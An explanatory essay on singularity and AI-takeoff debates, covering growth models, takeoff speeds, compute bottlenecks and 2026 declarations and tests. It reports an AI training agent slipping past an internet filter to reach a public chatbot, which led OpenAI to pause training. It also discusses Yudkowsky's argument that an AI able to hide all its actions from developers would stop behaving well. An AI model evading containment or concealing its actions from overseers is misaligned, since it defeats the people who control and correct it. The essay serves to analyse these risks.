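A series of smaller decisions, each hard to reverse, is an intermediate case between a single seizure of power and a slow drift. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. New developments would then force such decisions in rapid succession, on matters such as new weapons, the rights of digital minds and who owns resources in space. If a century of progress took five years, a legislature that needed two years to pass a law would fall behind by what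 is now forty years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot just make AI safe and leave every other problem to it, partly because some opportunities to address those problems end early. For example, two countries might agree to share the gains from AI while neither knows which of them will lead. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree, and a superintelligent adviser that arrives later cannot make them uncertain again. On this view, there may be no single point of no return, because each issue has its own deadline and some deadlines may pass before any machine is more intelligent than people.

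### Could anyone tell?

The event horizon of a black hole is a good metaphor for a deadline that passes unnoticed. Gravity pulls harder on the nearer end of a falling body than on the farther end, and the difference at the horizon is smaller for larger black holes. If someone two metres tall fell feet first into a black hole with ten times the mass of the Sun, the difference at the horizon would be about 20 million times the Earth's surface gravity, so they would die before reaching it. If the black hole had four million times the Sun's mass, roughly that of the one at the centre of our galaxy, the difference would be about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's surface gravity. They would feel nothing as they crossed the horizon, and would then have at most about a minute to live.

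More careful measurement would not help a crew detect an event horizon as they crossed it. The horizon separates light that will eventually escape from light that never will, so its position depends on the future. If a huge spherical shell of matter were collapsing from every side towards a spaceship drifting in empty space, the horizon would form at the centre and spread outwards, and it could pass the ship before the shell arrived. The crew would be weightless and every instrument would read normally, but they could no longer get out.

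A point of no return in human affairs would be hard to see for a similar reason. Whether people passed one this year depends on what they could still do in later years, which nobody can measure today. But while no effort can get a ship back across a horizon, a hundred million campaigners may be able to reverse a social outcome that a hundred could not.

Formal powers are a poor guide to whether a point of no return has passed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right to switch a system off, and physical access to the machines, after it has lost any workable alternative to the system. A hospital that runs on AI still has a power switch, but its staff may not dare to use it. Good performance can be misleading too. In Battu's model, people whose capacity has fallen can still do familiar work efficiently, and the loss shows only when conditions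 change.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the complexity of new laws. These figures could show the direction of change but not where the threshold lies. Identifying the thresholds is one of the research questions their paper leaves open.

A more direct test is to try going back while it is still easy. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills", in which people practise working without AI, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems and tested procedures for switching to them. If a hospital runs safely for a day without its AI, it has not passed a point of no return for outages of that length. If the drill fails, there may still be time to retrain the staff.

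Drills would work for skills and infrastructure, but nobody can rehearse the loss of political influence or a rival's decisive advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* advises people to prepare without waiting for proof, because those who wait until they are certain that an intelligence explosion is coming will be too late. It calls this the "evidence dilemma" and argues that much of the preparation would have little downside if the explosion never came.

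### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Leaders of two AI companies have nevertheless said where humanity stands relative to the singularity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." This suggests a point of no return, but he goes on to describe accelerating progress as "one smooth curve" and writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He expects people to adapt to almost anything and to correct their mistakes as they go.

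He comes closest to claiming irreversibility when he writes that the "least-likely part of the work is behind us", meaning the scientific insights that led to systems such as GPT-4. This implies at most that superintelligence is now likely, not that people could not stop it or have lost their influence over the result. The essay's implicit definition of the singularity is therefore much closer to Kurzweil's accelerating change than to a discontinuity.

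In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC7's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, bringing rapid progress that may be difficult to control fully. That explanation, which would make the singularity Good's intelligence explosion or the start of one, is ABC7's own. In the remarks it quoted, Altman said only that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about, not very seriously, at lunch.

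Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. In *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He believes that 2026 brought convincing evidence that it has begun. His evidence includes AI systems supplying core insights for solving long-standing mathematical problems, helping to design drugs now in trials and learning to run laboratory equipment. He also reports that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

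Clark quotes Vinge's line about a point where "our models must be discarded", but his evidence is about speed. He also tells his audience that everyone can share in the benefits if people show foresight and restraint, which would be useless advice to anyone inside an event horizon.

By December, Altman was describing the singularity as still to come. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying in a podcast released on 6 December that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He also called for common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, and said he regretted reaching this conclusion. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he wants limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that things people cannot understand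 may also be harder to control. These remarks imply a definition close to Vinge's, in which prediction and understanding fail.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Definition it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | Past the event horizon | Smooth, accelerating change |
| July 2026 | Altman | In the singularity | AI that improves itself, on ABC7's reading |
| October 2026 | Clark | It has begun | Science moving too fast for people to keep up |
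| December 2026 | Altman | On the eve of it | People can no longer predict or understand AI |

If Altman's three statements all refer to one event, they are in the wrong order, since nobody can be past a horizon one year and approaching it the next. They are consistent if the meaning changed between them. For example, AI might have begun to speed up its own development by July, while people could still follow what it was doing in December.

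Neither man argues that a point of no return has passed, although both borrow the phrase "event horizon". Altman's call for limits assumes that companies and governments can still impose them. Both men help run companies that are building the technology, and Clark openly describes himself as both a narrator of events and a participant in them. Their involvement doesn't make them wrong, but their declarations are weaker evidence than the research results behind them.

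### Stopping for eleven days

OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 is a more concrete test of whether people can still stop. On 20 September, an AI agent doing a search task in training, with access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had checked the repair and looked for further weaknesses by attacking its own system.

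The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access and says a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its kill switch had failed in September, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

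It was OpenAI's second pause in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August the company had halted one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Both pauses are good evidence against the claim that AI development is already as unstoppable as an avalanche, because a leading company stopped its most advanced work for days and restarted it when it chose to.

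They are much weaker evidence that the world could stop. OpenAI acted alone, on its own computers, for a short time and under conditions it set. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage grows the longer a pause lasts. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about an eighth of its lead in an eleven-day pause and all of it in a three-month pause. Political will may also fade during a longer pause.

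The pause also followed a breach that OpenAI knew about, in a training run it managed to stop. A hard takeoff of 100 hours would take less than half of those eleven days, so the halt would have to come within the first hours. A gradual loss of influence might never produce an incident alarming enough to make anyone stop, and a pause in training would not reduce the dependence on AI systems already in use.

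A halt by every leading developer at once would be a harder test. OpenAI appears to accept that it cannot arrange one alone, and in *AI policy window* it promises to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

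## The singularity as fast but continuous change, or no singularity at all

A halt is easier to time if progress is smooth, because people can follow a trend and stop before it reaches a level they fear. Many writers on AI expect smooth progress. They disagree about whether to call the result a singularity, but most predict faster change than anyone alive has seen. Other writers don't expect change that fast.

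### Kurzweil's smooth exponential

Kurzweil uses the word "singularity" for fast but continuous change. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines it as "a future period" of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil (2001) had already written in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture" and that growth stays finite. He argues that people will see a rupture only because they cannot keep up with a nearly vertical curve. He also expects people to merge with their machines, and those who did so would speed up along with the technology.

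According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, and success attracts more money. His best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend continued through five kinds of hardware, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Kurzweil therefore expected it to outlast Moore's law, which he thought would end by 2019.

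He also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. A steady doubling would produce about 14,800 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of 2000, and the first hundred would take until 2030. Kurzweil's own figures are higher, at about 20,000 years for the century and a hundred in the first 25, which fits his assumption that the doubling time is also shrinking. The larger problem is that there is no agreed way to count years of progress, whereas anyone can check the price of computing, so the broader claim is much less secure than the graph of computers.

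Kurzweil also says the trend is reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee. If you plot ten doublings, the line seems to turn upwards around the seventh or eighth. If you plot twenty, the turn moves to the seventeenth or eighteenth.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity has a different basis, a threshold he picked on a smooth curve. *The Singularity Is Near* gives 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. If machine intelligence doubles every year, a threshold of a million times would move the singularity to about 2035. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he keeps 2045 and still expects AI to match people across a wide range of mental tasks by 2029. The sixteen years between the two events would be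 a soft takeoff by Vinge's standards.

### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropian movement, preferred a different word to "singularity". In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, he challenged two assumptions, which Vinge restated in his reply. The first is that superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically once AI reaches human level. The second is that everything will then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

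More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. A machine that thought faster would still have to wait for experiments and for slower colleagues. It would have an advantage over one scientist, but a community of scientists can also speed up research by dividing it. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

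The second assumption seemed even less plausible to More. A superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation to change the world, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of existing organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work. One superintelligence would therefore make little difference, but a great many could speed up the whole economy, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

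His point about human scientists is weaker than it looks, because developers can copy software, edit it and run the new version the same afternoon, and scientists cannot do this with a brain. His point about cooperation is stronger, because it applies however intelligent the machine is. Elsewhere in his replies, Vinge explained why he expected a very fast transition, but he told More that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it.

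Vinge also suggested an early sign of whether software would hold progress back and prevent a singularity. If programmers kept specifying every step of their systems, he would bet against a singularity. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, a singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as if they were animals. The boom in neural networks, which learn from examples, began in 2012, within his fifteen years, so by his test a future without a singularity became less likely.

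The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a mathematical objection in the same discussion. He said that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity from an equation, and that the real world always supplies one, since nothing works perfectly. Solomonoff's series of ever shorter doublings follows the equation dI/dt = I²/4, where *I* is the machine's level and *t* is measured in years. It reaches infinity after four years. With a small resistance added, the equation becomes

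dI/dt = I²/4 − I³/4,000

and growth stops when *I* reaches 1,000. At a level of 10, the resistance removes only 1 per cent of the growth, so early measurements would hardly distinguish the two equations. Benford's point rules out the infinity, which Vinge had never claimed. A thousandfold rise within a few years could still transform human affairs.

### Hanson on growth

In 1998 Hanson objected to the feedback itself. He thought many people imagined a single engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter, with each improvement as hard as the one before. If the first improvement takes a week, each later one takes slightly less time, and infinitely many fit into 101 weeks.

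But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first. Suppose each one is 2 per cent harder than the last. After 70 improvements the engineer works twice as fast, but the next improvement takes about two weeks, and the explosion never happens. Hanson gave several examples. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made chip designers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips became harder to design.

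He also distinguished a larger economy from a faster-growing one. Suppose faster thinking cuts the cost of many kinds of work and raises world output by 20 per cent. An economy that had been growing at 3 per cent a year would jump once and then return to 3 per cent growth, though output would stay a fifth higher than it would have been. A singularity would require such gains to keep coming.

Finney replied on the mailing list that total computing power might soon exceed total brainpower, and could then grow to thousands or millions of times as much. Hanson considered this possibility and calculated that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at the then-current rate, the economy might double every two years. He was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, though it would mean growth of 41 per cent a year. His disagreement with Vinge was therefore partly about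 how much change counts as a singularity. He held a similar view in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for takeoff speed based on world output, which economists already measure, instead of intelligence. According to AI Impacts, the test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the economy would go from ordinary growth to doubling in a year or less without this intermediate stage.

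"Slow" is misleading here. At 3 per cent growth, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year. If the next doubling took two years and the one after that took one, output would rise eightfold in seven years. An eightfold rise would take 70 years at 3 per cent. AISafety.info notes that Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely" even though he predicts a slow takeoff.

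*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a simple model in which AI can do anything that people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. AI output triples every year, and human output stays at 100 in the table.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7.1% |
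| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 150% |

Output falls just short of doubling between years 1 and 5, and even slight growth in human output would make up the difference. The first doubling within a year comes after that, between years 5 and 6, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. Still, an economist would have seen nothing unusual in year 1.

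If AI output grows tenfold every year, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI has added only 12.5 per cent to human output. The test classes this takeoff as fast even though AI output grew smoothly, because it measures how much economic warning people get, not whether the technology itself jumped.

A slow takeoff might reach superintelligence sooner than a fast one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* imagines an early coding assistant doing 1 per cent of the work of building the next AI, with later systems doing 2, 5 or 50 per cent. Suppose the remaining research would take people ten years without AI. They do the first five years' worth alone, then AI does half of the next three years' worth and four-fifths of the last two. If AI's share takes almost no time, the whole project takes 6.9 years. If AI gives no help until the end, it takes ten. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for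 "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* therefore recommends calling this kind of takeoff smooth or continuous.

Christiano expects smooth change mainly because people can usually build a worse version of something before a good one. An AI slightly worse than a transformative one should have almost as large an effect, so the world should already look very strange by the time the better one arrives. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

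### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains how smooth progress could compress a century of technology into less than ten years once AI can match human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of human research effort at under 5 per cent a year. They estimated in 2025 that the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it could do about ten times as much work as a year earlier. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI systems doing research by 25 every year.

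More researchers do not bring progress in proportion, for two reasons. They duplicate one another's work, and discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model that includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = αS^λ / A^β

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work and *β* at 2.4 to allow for discoveries getting harder to make. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, growth in technology settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

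For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort must first rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. The difficulty of making discoveries then also rises ten times as fast, so effort must keep growing by 40 per cent a year to maintain the new pace, which amounts to another 29-fold increase over ten years. In total, effort must rise about 620-fold, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round to 600.

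In this model, as in Hanson's argument, a single increase in research effort does not raise growth permanently. If effort jumped 21.5-fold and then returned to growing at 4 per cent a year, technology would eventually return to growing at 1.25 per cent a year. Achieving a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on effort continuing to rise. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in total. In the model, this produces more than three hundred years of progress.

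Experiments are the main difficulty because they need laboratories, equipment and often time, as when a drug trial has to follow patients for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse test a harsher model, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then speeds up technological progress only about thirteen times, even before accounting for discoveries becoming harder. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" under these assumptions.

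They still expect a century of progress in a decade, partly because AI could design far better experiments, and partly because fast fields can make up for slow ones in the average. The second reason is less reassuring, because a decade with a century of progress in mathematics and none in medicine might meet the average but would give patients no better treatments.

To show how such a decade would feel, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. The compressed history is still continuous, but people would have to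 make every decision in a tenth of the time. Altman's account of a "gentle singularity" rests on his assumption that they could adapt to such a pace.

AI researchers have been divided on whether progress will speed up this much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their views on the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was a 41 to 60 per cent chance that the argument was broadly correct, as it had been since the first survey in 2016. These answers predate the AI results of 2025 and 2026.

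### The case that no singularity is coming

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim needs strong evidence because growth would have to speed up and stay fast through many rounds of improvement, and such sustained acceleration is rare.

He gives several reasons to expect it to slow down. Good ideas become harder to find. By one estimate, keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This also weakens Kurzweil's argument, since the smooth curve depended on a huge increase in effort. A process can improve only as fast as its slowest essential part, and physical limits and costs restrict how far hardware can grow. More computing power also need not bring a proportional increase in intelligence.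 In chess, programs have needed exponentially more computing power to make steady gains in playing strength.

Thorstad then argues that the best-known defenders of the hypothesis have not answered these objections. He argues that Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes what is in dispute. Bostrom suggests that improving an AI may stay easy for a long time, but Thorstad finds his examples too speculative to establish this.

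These are good objections to an explosion that feeds itself indefinitely. They are weaker against a decade of very fast progress, because MacAskill and Moorhouse already include the growing difficulty of discovery in their model. They predict fast progress because they expect effort to grow faster than difficulty. They also accept that most feedback from new technology dies out. Xerox's first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959, presumably helped the company's staff design better photocopiers, but it did not set off runaway improvement in photocopiers.

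Whether progress in AI software accelerates depends on whether each doubling of research effort keeps at least doubling the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that estimates from several kinds of software suggest it usually does, and they put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. Those odds do not refute Thorstad, but they are too high for him to dismiss the possibility of acceleration.

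The economist John Quiggin is more dismissive. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He thinks the most relevant part of the review today is its discussion of Moore's law and the elasticity of demand, which is how much more people buy when a price falls. Elasticity matters because a product's effect on the economy depends on how much people spend on it. If computing accounts for 3 per cent of spending and its price falls by 40 per cent a year, it adds only about 1.2 percentage points to growth. That contribution shrinks if people spend less on computing overall as it gets cheaper.

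This is a good reason not to infer economic growth directly from a graph of computing power. But the argument assumes that AI is one product among many. An AI that could do most kinds of work would compete for the income that now goes to labour, and its share of spending could become very large. The joke about fusion is also out of date, given the mathematical results that Clark cited.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may transform the economy, as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. They distinguish between how fast AI methods improve, how fast developers turn them into useful products, and how fast people and organisations change the way they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Regulation and caution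 slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether superintelligence is a useful idea. They are more concerned with a machine's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, than with its intelligence. They think people can limit that power even if they cannot limit intelligence. They doubt that more intelligence always brings better results. For example, they predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. They expect many jobs to become a matter of directing and checking AI systems.

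Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that calling AI a "normal technology" did not mean it was trivial or predictable. They also published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger and more general kind, which would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether anyone will build it soon.

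### Slow diffusion and sudden change in the laboratory

People who expect a discontinuity can accept almost everything in *AI as Normal Technology* about how slowly the economy adopts new tools. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky's main forecast was that the world economy would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. He expected no years of very fast growth in between, because regulation and habit would keep weaker AI from having much effect. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay after that was bureaucratic.

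*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of this delay. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the final trial results, perhaps because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An AI that designed vaccines a thousand times faster would not have shortened that wait.

A laboratory faces fewer of these obstacles when it uses AI in its own research. It needs no regulator's approval to let a model write code or plan an experiment, and its staff already know how the model works. Hospitals' slow adoption of AI is therefore poor evidence about how quickly AI could improve AI. But laboratories have bottlenecks too. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI researchers must choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

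Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. He argued that a small improvement in ability could suddenly change an AI's behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its actions from its developers would have a reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't, but it would lose that reason once it could hide everything. He again cited chimpanzees, which share most of the design of the human brain but have come nowhere near reaching the Moon.

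Christiano thought the comparison with chimpanzees was the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and any talent for science would have been an accident. Developers deliberately make each AI as useful as they can, so the version just before a breakthrough should already be valuable. This is a strong reply where usefulness is what matters, but it does not address the example of concealment, because no developer is trying to make an AI gradually better at deceiving its developers.

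A sudden change in a laboratory would still have to reach the rest of the world. Max More thought a superintelligence would need other people's money and cooperation, which would slow it down to their pace. Vinge, replying to Benford, thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people they had left behind. Slow diffusion protects people only while an AI needs their permission or their labour. Until an AI needs neither, Yudkowsky's forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's both allow for ordinary economic growth, so several more years of it would not show which is right.

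## Could the transition take only hours?

A takeoff lasting hours would have to happen inside a laboratory or its computers. Vinge's figure of perhaps less than 100 hours requires either many rounds of improvement or a few that each bring an enormous gain. A full round now takes months. Whether a faster mind could cut that to hours depends on how much of the time is spent thinking.

### The steps in one round

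Someone first has to think of a change, such as a new way of training a model. Engineers then write the code and test the idea in small experiments. If it works, the company uses it in a full training run, which adjusts billions of numbers inside a model to fit its data. Staff then test the new model and start using it, and it can help with the next round. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides this work into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

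AI can already solve some very hard problems in days. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes that an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Training a new leading model takes much longer, about three months according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The table uses that figure for the training run, and its other numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

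| Step | Days of thinking | Days of waiting for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an idea | 10 | 0 |
| Writing code | 20 | 0 |
| Small experiments | 10 | 20 |
| Training run | 0 | 90 |
| Testing | 10 | 10 |
| Deployment | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 120 |

If an AI did the thinking 100 times faster, the 60 days would shrink to about 14 hours, but the round would still take just over 120 days. Even instant thought would shorten the round by only a third. In practice, companies prepare the next model while the current one trains, and they put many ideas into each run. The length of the training run then limits them to about four rounds a year.

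Better thinking can also shorten the wait by leading to methods that get the same result from less computation. But with a method that is twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, not both. Cutting a 90-day run to 100 hours would take a 22-fold gain in efficiency, and if the company used all of that gain for speed, the new model would be no better than the old one.

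Some improvements don't require a full training run. Developers can give an existing model a little extra training, better instructions or more tools. Forethought thinks developers could build and test some of these post-training enhancements in a day. A takeoff within hours would probably have to begin with such changes.

### A floor under the doubling time

In Solomonoff's series, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. If each doubling needed a training run of at least 30 days, the first five would still take two years, one year, six months, three months and 46 days. The sixth would take 30 days instead of 23, and every later one would also take 30.

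Growth then settles at about twelve doublings a year, which multiplies the machine's level by about 4,600. The level never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of doublings can occur before any given date.

The floor delays a thousandfold rise by less than four months, from just under four years to about 4.3 years. Its main effect is to remove the final rush, since the machine's level would rise by only about 10 per cent in any 100 hours. People who checked every week could follow that rise, though they might not be able to do much about it.

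A minimum length for each round does not limit how much one round can achieve. If a single 30-day run brought a thousandfold gain, people would see no change for a month and then a machine far more capable than the last one. The minimum length is therefore a good argument against an hours-long takeoff through many small steps, but a weak one against a takeoff through one large step.

### Software, chips and factories

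The length of the wait also depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways to run existing models. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Room for growth |
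|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ |

The last column gives Forethought's rough estimate of how much each loop could multiply effective computing power before nearing physical limits. Effective computing power counts better software as extra hardware, so a method that gets the same result with half the computation doubles it. Capturing all the Sun's energy would increase chip production by another factor of 10⁹.

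Forethought expects companies to automate the software loop first, because the work is entirely virtual and they already have data on how their staff do it. If that loop is strong enough, it could produce an intelligence explosion using only existing chips. If not, the explosion might require better chips, or robots that build chip factories. Each added loop makes acceleration more likely but its start less sudden. Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

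It uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's test for acceleration, which is whether *r*, the number of times software performance doubles when total research effort doubles, is greater than 1. The threshold is 1 because, once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good also provides twice as much research effort on the same chips. Forethought estimates that *r* is 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

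The same number determines how quickly the doubling time would shrink. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as much effort goes into it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes three months, roughly as long as effective training compute has been taking to double.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | When doublings take less than ten hours |
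|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | From the 48th, after 27 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | From the 12th, after 7½ months |

At the central estimate, the software would reach its limits before doublings got as short as a few hours. A 10¹²-fold improvement is about forty doublings, and the fortieth would still take about a day. An *r* just above 1.25 would bring doublings under ten hours before that point, but only because this calculation ignores the time it takes to train each new model.

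Forethought thinks progress could conceivably become about 100 times as fast as it has been, with effective computing power doubling every day or so. At that speed, it would grow 18-fold in 100 hours. By Forethought's figures, the jump from one main GPT model to the next, such as GPT-2 to GPT-3, corresponds to a roughly thousandfold increase or a little more. Vinge's 100 hours would therefore cover less than half of one such jump, and making all the possible improvements in software would take about forty days. In the fastest of Forethought's three scenarios, the software explosion takes months.

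### Would research run out of computing power?

Those calculations assume that AI researchers need only time to think. Sceptics reply that machine learning researchers also have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and that a software explosion does not provide any more computers for those experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also considers a more precise version of this objection from economics, which depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power. A standard formula for two inputs is

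Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is research output, *L* is the amount of thinking, and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. All three start at 1. The number *ρ* (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is −1, unlimited thinking with the same computers can at most double research output. If *ρ* is −0.2, the maximum is 32 times the original output. As *ρ* approaches zero, the maximum grows without limit.

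Forethought believes that thinking can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. For example, researchers with more time to think can plan an experiment more carefully and learn more from its result. It concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of computing power will not slow a software explosion until its late stages.

Even if a bottleneck limited the speedup to a factor of 32, a laboratory could make a year's progress in about 11 days. A takeoff that required several years' worth of progress could not then happen in 100 hours, but governments would struggle to respond at either speed.

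### What the 2026 tests measured

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, directly tested how far good judgement can replace computing power. They gave AI models eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Each run could use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work under the same limits, at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best expert on each.

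If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it could match 40 hours of expert experiments in about 17. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If that continued for another year, the best model would need just over one hour to match the same 40 hours of experiments.

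This is strong evidence that AI can get much more out of small experiments. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but improvement in the models' final scores has not accelerated. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

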